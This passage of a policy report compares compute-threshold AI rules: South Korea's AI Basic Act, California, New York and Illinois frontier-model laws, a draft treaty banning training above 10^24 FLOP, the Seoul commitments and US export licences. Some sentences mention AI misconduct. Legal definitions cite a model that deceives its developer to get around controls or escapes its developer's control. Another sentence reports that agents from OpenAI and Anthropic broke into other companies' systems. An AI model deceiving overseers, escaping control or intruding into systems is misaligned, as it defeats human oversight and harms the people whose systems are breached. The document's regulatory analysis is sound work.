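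Parliament may change the law before any national model reaches the threshold. Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, members introduced nine bills to amend the Act, according to 안 (2026), *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One, from opposition lawmaker Kim Sung-won, would let the state designate models as high-risk and supervise them if they seriously threaten national security or public safety.

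### When a foreign firm needs a representative

The Act applies to AI developed abroad if it affects users or the market in South Korea. A foreign company with no address or office in the country must appoint a local representative if it meets any one of these conditions, which the International Trade Administration lists in dollars as well as won:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year;
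- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million) in the previous year;
- at least one million daily users in South Korea, on average, over the last three months of the previous year;
- a fine for failing to comply with a suspension or corrective order.

The representative submits the developer's safety results to the ministry and, according to Cooley, is legally responsible for answering the government's questions. The second condition is the most likely to apply to a start-up. Only the condition about users mentions South Korea, so an Indian company with $7 million in worldwide AI sales could need a representative after winning its first Korean customers. The requirement to appoint a representative doesn't depend on training compute.

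### Which rule a Korean model would meet first

A South Korean national model offered in the EU will probably come under the European duties that start at 10^25 FLOP well before its training compute reaches 10^26. Among the rules that start at 10^26, South Korea's AI Basic Act could be the first to apply, because it covers even a model that serves only Korean government offices, schools and companies and has no link to California or New York. The Act also has no revenue threshold, so a start-up like Upstage would have the same duties as SK Telecom.

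American law could apply first to a Korean company that already does business in the United States. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the state's law defines a frontier developer as anyone who "has trained or initiated the training of" a model above 10^26 FLOP. If the training run took half a year, the company would become a frontier developer in California half a year before its cumulative compute met the condition in South Korea. If the ministry then decided that the finished model was not advanced enough, Article 32 would never apply to it, but the American laws would.

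### What the three states demand

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as do most parts of Illinois's SB 315, which became law in the summer of 2026. All three cover foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and New York and Illinois borrowed much of their wording from California.

Some of California's duties apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. According to ZwillGen, an American law firm, the report must include a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents. In BSA's summary, these include harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes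 death or injury, and theft of a model's weights that leads to death, injury or damage to property. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

Large frontier developers have to do much more. Their main duty, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), is to write, follow and publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how the company manages catastrophic risk. California and New York define that risk by what a model might do in a single incident: give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, commit certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

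Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. Neither California nor New York requires this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois also makes large developers run an anonymous channel for employees to report problems, send monthly updates to those who use it, and give officers and directors a quarterly summary. The framework must cover, among other things, how the company assesses catastrophic risk, approves models for release and uses outside evaluators, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

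### Developers abroad

None of the three laws exempts foreign companies. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that they cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which in practice means every major frontier developer worldwide.

New York's reach is less clear for open-weight models, which most of the national programs release. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the law covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. If a New York bank downloaded an LG model and ran it on its own servers, the model would be operating in New York, and LG might be covered. Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models* instead says the law applies to developers who themselves develop, deploy or operate a frontier model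 there. On that reading, the law would not cover LG unless it did one of those things in New York, for example by selling API access.

New York's law may not cover state-run developers and universities. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* gives the Act's definition of a "person", which lists individuals, companies and associations and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". TII, as an Abu Dhabi government body, could argue that it does not meet this definition. A state-owned company such as HUMAIN would have a weaker case, because the list includes corporations. The Act also exempts accredited universities engaged in academic research, and this could cover MBZUAI if New York recognises its accreditation and treats its work as academic. California's law has no such exemption.

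A court would still have to enforce any penalty against a foreign company. A state attorney general has much more leverage over SK Telecom or LG, which need American partners and customers, than over a company that only posts its weights on a public website.

The federal government might also override state laws. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that the federal AI Action Plan threatened action against states with burdensome AI rules and that members of Congress kept introducing bills to pre-empt state laws, though Steptoe thought the bills were unlikely to pass.

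### Whose revenue counts toward $500 million

California, New York and Illinois all count affiliates' revenue. California's test is whether a developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year (DLA Piper, 2025). Morrison Foerster describes the same test in New York, and its *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it in Illinois. An affiliate is usually a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner.

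At the exchange rate the International Trade Administration uses, $500 million is about 755 billion won. SK Telecom and Saudi Aramco each have many times that revenue on their own. LG AI Research is a laboratory without large sales of its own, but it would qualify through the LG group. HUMAIN is a young company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, so the revenue of the fund and of the other companies the fund controls would probably count too. Upstage and Sarvam are far below the threshold. Upstage's consortium partners don't change that, because working together on a model does not make them affiliates.

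Investors' revenue could put Sarvam above the floor. Steptoe writes that affiliates potentially include "major investors". A minority stake would not normally give control, so the shares that the Indian government takes in return for its support should leave Sarvam below the floor. If a foreign technology company bought a majority, its revenue would count too.

The revenue floor matters to start-ups because New York's original law would have covered them. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the first version defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million on such models in total. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs at least $198 million at autumn 2026 prices, so any start-up that paid for one would have qualified, however little it earned. The amendment of March 2026 replaced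 this spending test with a revenue test. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) is out of date on this point, as it still gives the $100 million test as part of New York's law.

Revenue is a reasonable measure of who can afford compliance staff, but not of danger. The revenue floor addresses the objection that such rules hold back small newcomers, though only for newcomers without a rich owner. Two of the three teams remaining in the South Korean competition are above the floor. Even if the ministry gave all three the same chips and they trained models of the same size, American law would treat the third team differently.

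| | South Korea, AI Basic Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (FLOP) | At least 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| In force | 22 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Other conditions | Most advanced technology, and broad and serious potential impact | Most duties only if revenue with affiliates exceeds $500 million | Same revenue floor; academic research exempt | Same revenue floor |
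| Main duties | Manage risks, handle incidents, submit results to the minister | Transparency report and incident reports; large developers also publish a safety framework | Similar to California | Similar to California, plus a yearly independent audit for large developers |
| Foreign reach | AI that affects users or the market in South Korea; some firms need a local representative | No exemption for foreign developers | Models developed, deployed or operated in New York | No exemption for foreign developers |
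| Penalty | Up to 30 million won; fines generally deferred until at least January 2027 | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations, for large developers | The state enforces the law; individuals cannot sue under it |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) is the source for New York's fines and reports that they started at $10 million and $30 million in earlier versions of the bill. A $1 million fine is about 50 times South Korea's maximum but only half a percent of the cost of the cheapest 10^26 FLOP run.

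### Two developers that cross in 2027

Suppose that two developers each train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2027, sooner than the national programs are likely to. One is the AI laboratory of a Korean conglomerate with yearly sales of 40 trillion won. The other is an independent Indian start-up with yearly revenue of $20 million, all from AI services. Both sell access to their models in the United States, Europe and South Korea. (All of these figures are invented.)

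The Korean laboratory meets South Korea's compute condition, so its duties under Article 32 depend on whether the ministry finds that the model meets the other two conditions. If so, the laboratory has to manage the model's risks and submit the results. If not, it still has the Act's ordinary duties, such as labelling AI-generated content.

In the United States, the conglomerate's sales of about $26 billion make the laboratory a large frontier developer from the start of training. It immediately needs a published framework in California and in New York, where the RAISE Act will be in force. Illinois requires transparency reports in 2027 and the framework from 1 January 2028. The first audit year starts on the same day if the laboratory qualified early in 2027. If it qualified on 1 December, the 90 days would run until 29 February 2028.

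The laboratory passed the European threshold at a twelfth of the computation, so it could probably reuse much of its EU compliance work in the American frameworks. The Illinois audit would be an additional requirement, as would South Korea's 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents if the ministry keeps it.

The Indian start-up has no compute-based duties in India, which has no compute threshold. To sell in South Korea without an office there, it needs a local representative because its AI revenue is about three times the $6.6 million limit. Article 32 applies to it on the same terms as to the conglomerate, and the ministry could decide that its model meets all three conditions.

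In California the start-up is a frontier developer but not a large one. It has to publish a transparency report and report critical incidents, but it doesn't need a framework. New York's civil enforcement covers only large developers, and Illinois's audit doesn't apply either. The EU grants no such relief, so its rules are the heaviest the start-up faces.

Raising money for the training run might end the start-up's exemption in the United States, though. At autumn 2026 prices, 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP costs about $240 million to $545 million, which is 12 to 27 times the start-up's yearly revenue. The Indian government covers only part of the compute costs of the start-ups it supports, so private investors would probably have to supply most of the money. If one of them took control of the start-up and the investor's corporate group had more than $500 million in yearly revenue, the start-up would be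 a large frontier developer too.

If the start-up stayed independent, it would become a large frontier developer only if its own revenue exceeded $500 million. If that happened in 2028, it would become one on 1 January 2029, and the Illinois audit requirement would apply from 1 April.

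## Proposed treaties, voluntary commitments and American export licences

American export controls have constrained national AI programs more than any compute threshold has. The thresholds in European, South Korean and American state law are higher than the compute used for almost every model the programs have trained, and the teams that explained the size of their models attributed it to chips, budgets and schedules. The American government pushed the United Arab Emirates away from Chinese suppliers in 2023 and cut foreign users off from a leading American model in June 2026.

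Researchers have also proposed international treaties with their own thresholds. If governments adopted them, these treaties would restrict national programs far more. The strictest would have forbidden most of South Korea's national models.

### A treaty that stops training at 10^24 FLOP

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, expects artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles. The United States and China would lead the treaty, which could last for decades.

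The draft bans any new training run above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold for systemic risk. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval in advance. The draft also bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP. At autumn 2026 prices, 10^24 FLOP costs $2 million to $4.5 million and 10^22 FLOP costs $20,000 to $45,000, so a university department could need an international permit for a project funded by a research grant.

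The next table applies the draft to a new training run as large as each of these national models.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Origin of the figure | Under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-V2 (UAE) | 6.3 × 10^24 | Calculated from reported figures | Forbidden |
| A.X K1 (South Korea) | 2.5 × 10^24 | SK Telecom's planned budget | Forbidden |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 (South Korea) | 1.8–2.8 × 10^24 | Calculated, with an assumed token count | Forbidden |
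| A.X K2 (South Korea) | 1.6 × 10^24 | Calculated from reported figures | Forbidden |
| Solar Open 2 (South Korea) | 1.1 × 10^24 | Calculated from reported figures | Forbidden |
| Motif 3 (South Korea) | 9.9 × 10^23 | Calculated from reported figures | Approval and monitoring |
| Sarvam 105B (India) | 7.4 × 10^23 | Calculated from reported figures | Approval and monitoring |
| Falcon2-11B (UAE) | 3.3 × 10^23 | Calculated from reported figures | Approval and monitoring |
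| Sarvam 30B (India) | 2.3 × 10^23 | Calculated from reported figures | Approval and monitoring |

Motif 3 escapes the ban by 1%, which is much smaller than the error in the estimate.

The ban covers only new training, so SK Telecom could keep using A.X K1 but could not train a successor of the same size. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and they accept that nobody could stop people from using the open-weight ones.

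The post-training limit would restrict some methods that national programs rely on. Any further training of a model made before the treaty would count as post-training. LG built K-EXAONE 2.0 by enlarging an earlier model and continuing to train it. On the assumptions in the table, this took 18 to 28 times the limit. A Gulf laboratory that fine-tuned Llama 3.1-405B could use up to 10^23 FLOP, which would take about two days on 1,000 B200 chips. Under European law, it could use about 130 times as much before becoming the model's provider.

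Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 because they think models trained below it with current algorithms are not yet dangerous, and because nobody knows at what scale danger begins. They call their numbers best guesses. They also considered an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. The draft tries to stop this trend by banning research into more efficient training.

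### What monitoring would mean for Sarvam

Sarvam 105B falls between the two thresholds. The Indian government would have to report the training run to the treaty's technical body before it began, and provide the training code, a FLOP estimate and supervised access to all the training data. Inspectors from the United States and China would then visit the data centre, where either side could refuse the run or demand changes. Sarvam could not start until both countries' inspectors had approved the run in writing. It could use only training methods from an approved list, and the technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model or order a pause.

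The rule would apply to nearly every serious use of Sarvam's cluster. At the speed SK Telecom assumed for similar chips, its 4,096 H100s would pass 10^22 FLOP in under two hours and 10^24 in just over a week. The cluster would also need monitoring, because the draft requires governments to declare any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and put it in a facility that inspectors can visit. Scher and colleagues picked 16 partly because that many chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24.

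### No vote, but access to chips

The draft gives latecomers neither a higher limit nor a vote. An executive council makes the decisions. Its first members are the United States and China, and each has a veto. Other countries may recommend amendments, attend a review conference every three years and join some of the council's discussions by invitation. The technical body can exempt activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but the draft's examples do not include a general-purpose model in a national language.

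In return, the draft presumes that members may buy AI chips and that non-members may not. Members can also keep running existing models on monitored hardware. In an early stage of the plan, countries would pool resources to benefit from AI without "fully independent programs", as Scher and colleagues put it. That would help a government that mainly wants better public services, but it offers little to one that started a sovereign program to stop depending on others.

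South Korea would have the best case for a seat on the council, which Scher and colleagues expect to grow. They mention states with particular leverage over AI development. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and two of them, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. The Gulf states might gain some influence as hosts, since Scher and colleagues suggest that rivals could move important data centres to third countries, which could seize the equipment if one side left the treaty. India has no comparable asset in chips.

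Saxena and Singh's comparison with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty fits this draft much better than it fits the thresholds now in law. Scher and colleagues model their preamble on that treaty and cite India among the countries that acquired nuclear weapons outside it. They want to make it impossible for a country to build superintelligence the same way. A country that stayed out would lose its supply of chips, and anyone who trained above the limit without permission would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. Taken literally, that presumption would cover an Indian laboratory that trained a copy of A.X K1. Members could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes on the hardware. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable every cluster above the 16-chip limit.

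The draft would also require OpenAI and Anthropic to stop large training runs, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead as a drawback of their plan. But the ban would preserve the current ranking, because the leaders would keep models they had trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP and Korean teams could no longer train models to the same level.

Scher and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that the political will for such a treaty did not exist. Their staged plan begins with talks and information exchanges between the United States and China, and the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI in September 2026. A dialogue is far from a limit on training, but it follows the pattern that Shrivastava of the IndiaAI Mission objected to in October, when he said the two countries should not write the rules alone.

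### Proposals with higher thresholds

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements. Four include a ban above a compute threshold, which is 10^24 FLOP in one proposal, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in two. Some older proposals were stricter. The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25. *Taking control* (2023), which proposed a moratorium above 10^24 FLOP, argued that the vast majority of AI development needs far less. That may still be true of AI development as a whole, but it is no longer true of national language models, since even the start-up Upstage has passed 10^24.

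Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, since revised) uses one of the thresholds, 10^27 FLOP. In his example, the American government would ask companies to stop any training run that might exceed that amount, and it would register runs above 10^25 FLOP by companies operating in the United States. A run of 10^27 FLOP costs about $2 billion to $4.5 billion at autumn 2026 prices. Of the sums the four governments have proposed for their own models, only South Korea's proposed GPU budget for 2027, about $2.9 billion, comes close. Of the national models, only Aramco's Metabrain might have needed registration.

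The proposal's treatment of distillation could still affect national programs. When a small model is trained on a large model's outputs, Aguirre would add the large model's training compute to the small model's total, whereas the European Commission leaves it out. If a Korean team distilled a foreign model trained with 10^26 FLOP, Aguirre's count for the Korean model would start at 10^26. The team might not know how much compute the foreign model used, because the leading American companies rarely publish it.

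Koopmanschap and Barten record that Aguirre would also require a licence for speeds above 10^18 FLOP per second, roughly the peak of 1,000 H100s. If the limit applies to a cluster's peak speed, Sarvam's chips reach about four times it and the chips that trained K2-V2 about three times. Neither developer has trained a model near Aguirre's 10^25 threshold.

### Why a low threshold depends on controlling chips

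A treaty with a low threshold is much harder to police than one with a high threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten studied how small a data centre must be to stay hidden from inspectors, and conclude that satellites can reliably spot facilities with about 10,000 H100s or more, which draw around 10 megawatts and need large cooling plants. A facility with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a supermarket or hospital, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

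At SK Telecom's assumed speed, 1,000 H100s would take about eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP but only a month to reach 10^24. Most clusters that have trained national models have closer to 1,000 chips than 10,000. Satellite images would therefore help enforce a limit at 10^26 but miss many violations of a limit at 10^24.

Koopmanschap and Barten base the 10,000-chip figure on a single open study and note that intelligence agencies may do better. Their analysis leaves out legal and sovereignty disputes. They think governments could track new chips more easily than find hidden ones, because so few companies make the parts. A treaty banning training at 10^24 FLOP would therefore depend on deciding who may receive chips, which the United States already does through export licences.

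### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at the start of a summit that the United Kingdom and South Korea co-hosted. The commitments do not depend on compute. The UK government's list of signatories includes G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) from the Emirates, and Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea. The signatories promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

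The commitments cover "frontier AI", which TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* describes as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities in almost the same words. TII's recent models are small, and the best South Korean model of August 2026 was well behind the leader. On a strict reading, then, none of the middle-power signatories has trained a model that the commitments cover.

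Naver and G42 nevertheless published frameworks. Naver's, from June 2024, calls for evaluations every three months, or sooner if a system's capabilities have grown sixfold, with the amount of computation as one indicator of that growth. Because this trigger is relative to the company's own models, it can apply to a developer far behind the frontier. G42's framework, from February 2025, focuses on models' ability to help with biological weapons and cyberattacks.

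The commitments have little connection with the models that South Korea and India are building. South Korea's science ministry dropped Naver's team from the national competition in January 2026. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) does not list the three remaining teams or India's Sarvam among the original sixteen signatories, although other organisations had joined by February 2025. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that ignores them risks only its reputation.

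### Licences for chips

The United States can influence a national program of any size because its companies supply most of the chips. Joshi notes that Nvidia alone supplied the GPUs for 52% of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index. The 2023 restrictions changed the Emirates' choice of suppliers and brought the country's security standards closer to American ones. No compute threshold has changed a government's policy to that extent. Joshi argues that the Emirates also benefited, securing more reliable access to advanced AI by hosting American supercomputers and investing in American firms.

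The US Commerce Department's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, issued in January 2025, would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, but exempted open-weight models. A company that wanted to store and run a large closed American model in Abu Dhabi could have needed permission for the model as well as for the chips.

The framework also limited chips by country. South Korea was one of 18 allies with almost unrestricted access. India, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia were in the large middle group, where each country was limited by default to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s for 2025–2027, though approved data-centre operators could exceed this ceiling. At SK Telecom's assumed speed, 50,000 H100s would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 60 days. The ceiling would have restricted the Gulf's plans to host foreign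 companies much more than any plan to train a national model.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, two days before companies had to start complying. It has since decided on exports buyer by buyer. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports to G42 and to Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN, each for the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that they meet security and reporting requirements. HUMAIN plans to install 18,000 chips first. If each chip ran at the speed SK Telecom achieved on B200s, either company could reach 10^25 FLOP with 35,000 chips in about a week and 10^26 in about two months.

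The licences give the US government influence over who uses the chips and how securely, and the Commerce Department can attach new conditions to the next shipment, but they do not hold the Gulf companies below the legal thresholds. It is also hard to find a national model that licences have made smaller. MBZUAI trained K2-V2 on about 3,200 H200s and Sarvam had more than 4,000 H100s, both American chips. The Korean teams used the chips their government or company could pay for.

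### The restriction on Mythos

In June 2026 the American government restricted the export of a finished model, Anthropic's Mythos, and use of the model outside the United States stopped, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Sovereign AI' Gains Momentum Amid U.S. Export Controls*. The restriction affected customers rather than developers, so a hospital or ministry that had built a service on Mythos could lose that service even if it had never trained a model.

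The interruption may have been short. Lee Jinwon, chief technology officer of the Korean company HyperAccel, told Asia Business Daily that he expected access to return to normal soon but that Washington could bring the controls back at any time. Ha Jung-woo, of South Korea's AI strategy committee, gave a similar warning at the end of August, which suggests that Washington had eased the controls by then.

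Asia Business Daily warns that if a country's public administration, defence or banking ran on foreign AI and the supplier's government restricted it, the country could lose access to national data, stop receiving model updates or face a sudden rise in prices. Korean AI companies stand to gain from such worries because they are trying to win customers in those sectors. The export controls also helped the national model project. A science ministry official told the newspaper that some people had doubted the project because good foreign models were already available, but that the controls had made the mood more positive. The ministry was also preparing "AI for All", a public chatbot service that would run on Korean models.

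Restrictions of this kind are harder to plan for than a compute threshold. Sarvam can calculate from a parameter count and a token count whether its next model will pass 10^25 FLOP, and decide before training whether the European market is worth the duties. A Korean bank had no similar way to tell in May whether it would still have Mythos in July. The restriction may also have brought South Korea closer to the thresholds. The science minister proposed the frontier program a month later, although his ministry had begun consulting experts in May.

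## Whether the thresholds should rise as computation gets cheaper

Cheaper chips are a reason to raise a compute threshold, because more developers can afford a run of 10^25 FLOP, which adds to the burden on developers and regulators even though the models are no more dangerous than before. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because the same 10^25 FLOP produces a more capable model. So far the EU has kept its threshold at 10^25, and South Korea, California and New York have kept theirs at 10^26.

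### The case for raising them

European lawmakers defined high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler take this to mean the most advanced models at any given time, because lawmakers who meant the frontier on a particular date would have named the date. On that reading, the Commission has to raise the compute threshold as the frontier advances, or the presumption will cover models that the definition does not. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reads the Act even more narrowly and argues that a model must also pose "systemic risk", which the Act defines separately.

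Regulators also have limited staff. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning expect the number of models above 10^25 FLOP to roughly double between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028, and warn that this could strain governments' capacity to enforce the rules. Officials who review safety reports for models three years behind the frontier have less time for the models at the frontier.

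The newcomers are also the developers least able to pay for compliance. In the earlier illustration, a compliance team of ten cost 10–23% as much as a training run of 10^25 FLOP but only 1–2% as much as a run of 10^26 FLOP.

Experience could provide another reason to raise the thresholds. Heim and Koessler point out that regulators chose these numbers as a precaution, because models above them might be dangerous. If years of testing show that models trained with 10^25 FLOP pose little risk, the threshold should rise. But Heim and Koessler add that a regulator who raises it only because computation has become cheaper accepts more risk to society.

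### The case for keeping or lowering them

A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is no less dangerous once other companies have built better models. At the rates of algorithmic progress that Epoch AI cites, 1.8- to 5.3-fold a year, a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 2028 would produce a model as capable as one that took between 3.2 × 10^25 and 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026.

Improvements after the main training run add to this. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can raise a model's abilities as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Developers can also use more computation during inference, when the model answers a question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could raise a model below a threshold to the level of models above it, but only up to a point, because a model as capable as GPT-4 might not make good use of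 100,000 times more inference. Counting inference would be awkward because the total would depend on how people use the model. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing threshold rule imposes duties based on inference.

In Heim and Koessler's view, a threshold should fall no faster than algorithms improve. Lowering it more slowly, or not at all, could be enough because society may learn to cope with a given ability and AI may help defenders as much as attackers.

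A lower legal threshold would cover many harmless developers. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compares the computation needed for several harmful campaigns using small models with that needed for common business and academic work. The two overlap so much that limits low enough to stop the attacks would disrupt a great deal of ordinary work. The paper is about limits on access to computation, such as export controls, but the overlap matters for legal thresholds too.

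### What a moving threshold would do to national models

A threshold that changes by rule could fall as algorithms improve, so that it always corresponds to the same level of ability, or rise with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning call the second kind "frontier-connected". In their example, a regulator would identify the largest model at the start of each three-month period and cover every new model within a factor of ten of it.

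The next table assumes that 10^25 FLOP corresponded to the right level of ability in 2024. For that year, it uses Google's Gemini Ultra as the largest training run, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. For later years, it uses Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, in which the largest run passes 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026 and 10^28 by the end of 2028.

| Threshold in FLOP (calculated) | 2024 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
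| Fixed, as in the EU | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Same ability, algorithms improve 1.8-fold a year | 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^23 |
| Same ability, algorithms improve 5.3-fold a year | 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| A tenth of the largest run | 5 × 10^24 | at least 10^26 | at least 10^27 |

In 2026, a threshold of 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP would cover MBZUAI's K2-V2, trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and perhaps LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 if its predecessor's training compute were included. A threshold of 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP would cover every South Korean national model and Sarvam's larger model. At the faster rate, the threshold would fall below 10^23 FLOP by 2028. The EU treats that level as a sign that a model is general-purpose, so nearly every general-purpose model would then count as a systemic risk.

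A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would rise as the largest runs grew, so models once above it could fall below it. In 2024, Aramco's Metabrain would have been above this threshold if Epoch's estimate is right, but Falcon-180B, trained with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, would already have been below it. No well-documented South Korean or Gulf model has used as much as a fifteenth of 10^26 FLOP.

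The programs planned for 2027 and 2028 would probably also fall below a threshold of 10^27 FLOP. If South Korea spent its whole proposed GPU budget at 40 million won per chip, it would have 96,000 chips. A 180-day training run on all of them, at the speed SK Telecom achieved, would use 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP. A fifth of Stargate UAE's first phase would reach 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in the same time. Both runs would exceed every threshold now in law.

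But a frontier-connected threshold would exempt models as capable as ones it once covered. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2028 could match one that took 3.2 × 10^26 to 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026, yet only the 2026 model would be covered. If the 2026 model could break into other companies' systems, as agents from OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer of 2026, the 2028 model probably could too, and most national programs would publish its weights.

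Such a threshold would also be hard to apply. Leading developers rarely publish their compute, so a laboratory in Abu Dhabi could not calculate the threshold itself. The Commission could use the totals that providers report to it, but then it would have to publish a number derived from confidential figures.

The threshold would at least give regulators a steadier workload, which Kumar and Manning forecast at about 15 new models a year. The actual counts for 2020 to 2023 varied more, at 7, 19, 16 and 11. Kumar and Manning leave open whether regulators should prefer this kind of threshold, because that depends on whether the danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier.

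### The dispute among researchers

Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter because a developer can estimate it before training, an outsider such as a cloud company can check it, and using less of it generally makes a model weaker. They argue that regulators should use it to find out which models exist and to require companies to examine them, and that the results should determine which safeguards a model needs. They think most AI rules should not depend on compute.

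The best-known critic is Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of Cohere, a Canadian AI company. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. One of her examples is Falcon-180B, an Emirati model that much smaller models, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B, easily outperform. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) is a shorter version of her case for policymakers, not a separate argument.

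The Falcon example is limited evidence because it compares a 2023 model, Falcon-180B, with a 2024 model, Llama 3, and therefore mixes the effect of size with a year of better data and methods. Heim and Koessler claim only that more compute makes a better model when the design and algorithm are the same.

Two national models released in 2026 offer a closer comparison. Motif 3 used about a third more training compute than Sarvam 105B (9.9 × 10^23 FLOP against 7.4 × 10^23), but scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index while Sarvam 105B scored 18. The publisher may have revised the index between the two measurements, but such a large gap is hard to explain by the difference in compute. Training compute is therefore a poor guide to which of two models is more capable when they differ by only a factor of two or three. This supports Hooker's view of models close to a threshold, but it does not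 refute the claim that a model with a hundred times the compute will usually be stronger.

Hooker also said that the thresholds risked being "decorative", because no deployed model met the American one and only a handful would meet the European one. By mid-2025, however, Epoch had listed 33 models above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Hooker proposes that regulators replace the fixed number with a yearly examination of the top 5–10% of models, ranked by an index of several measures of risk. She compares this with the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of median income and moves with wages. The result would depend on which models regulators counted. In 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP. A tenth of those is 32, almost exactly the number of models above 10^25 FLOP. If regulators also counted the thousands of small models on public websites, the top tenth would include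 models trained with much less compute.

Her index might also cover national models sooner than the current thresholds do. South Korea's science ministry said Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world. If regulators weighted general ability heavily and counted a few hundred models, Motif 3 would be in the top 5%, although its compute is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the South Korean one.

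Later papers mostly combine the two positions. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds no consensus: some researchers support compute thresholds if governments design them well, some reject them, and others accept them only alongside measures more directly tied to risk. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would use compute to set a model's minimum tier and tests for dangerous abilities to assign the upper tiers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues that governments should be able to pause AI development, would keep compute as the trigger because tests can miss unknown dangers, but would use tests to set the threshold.

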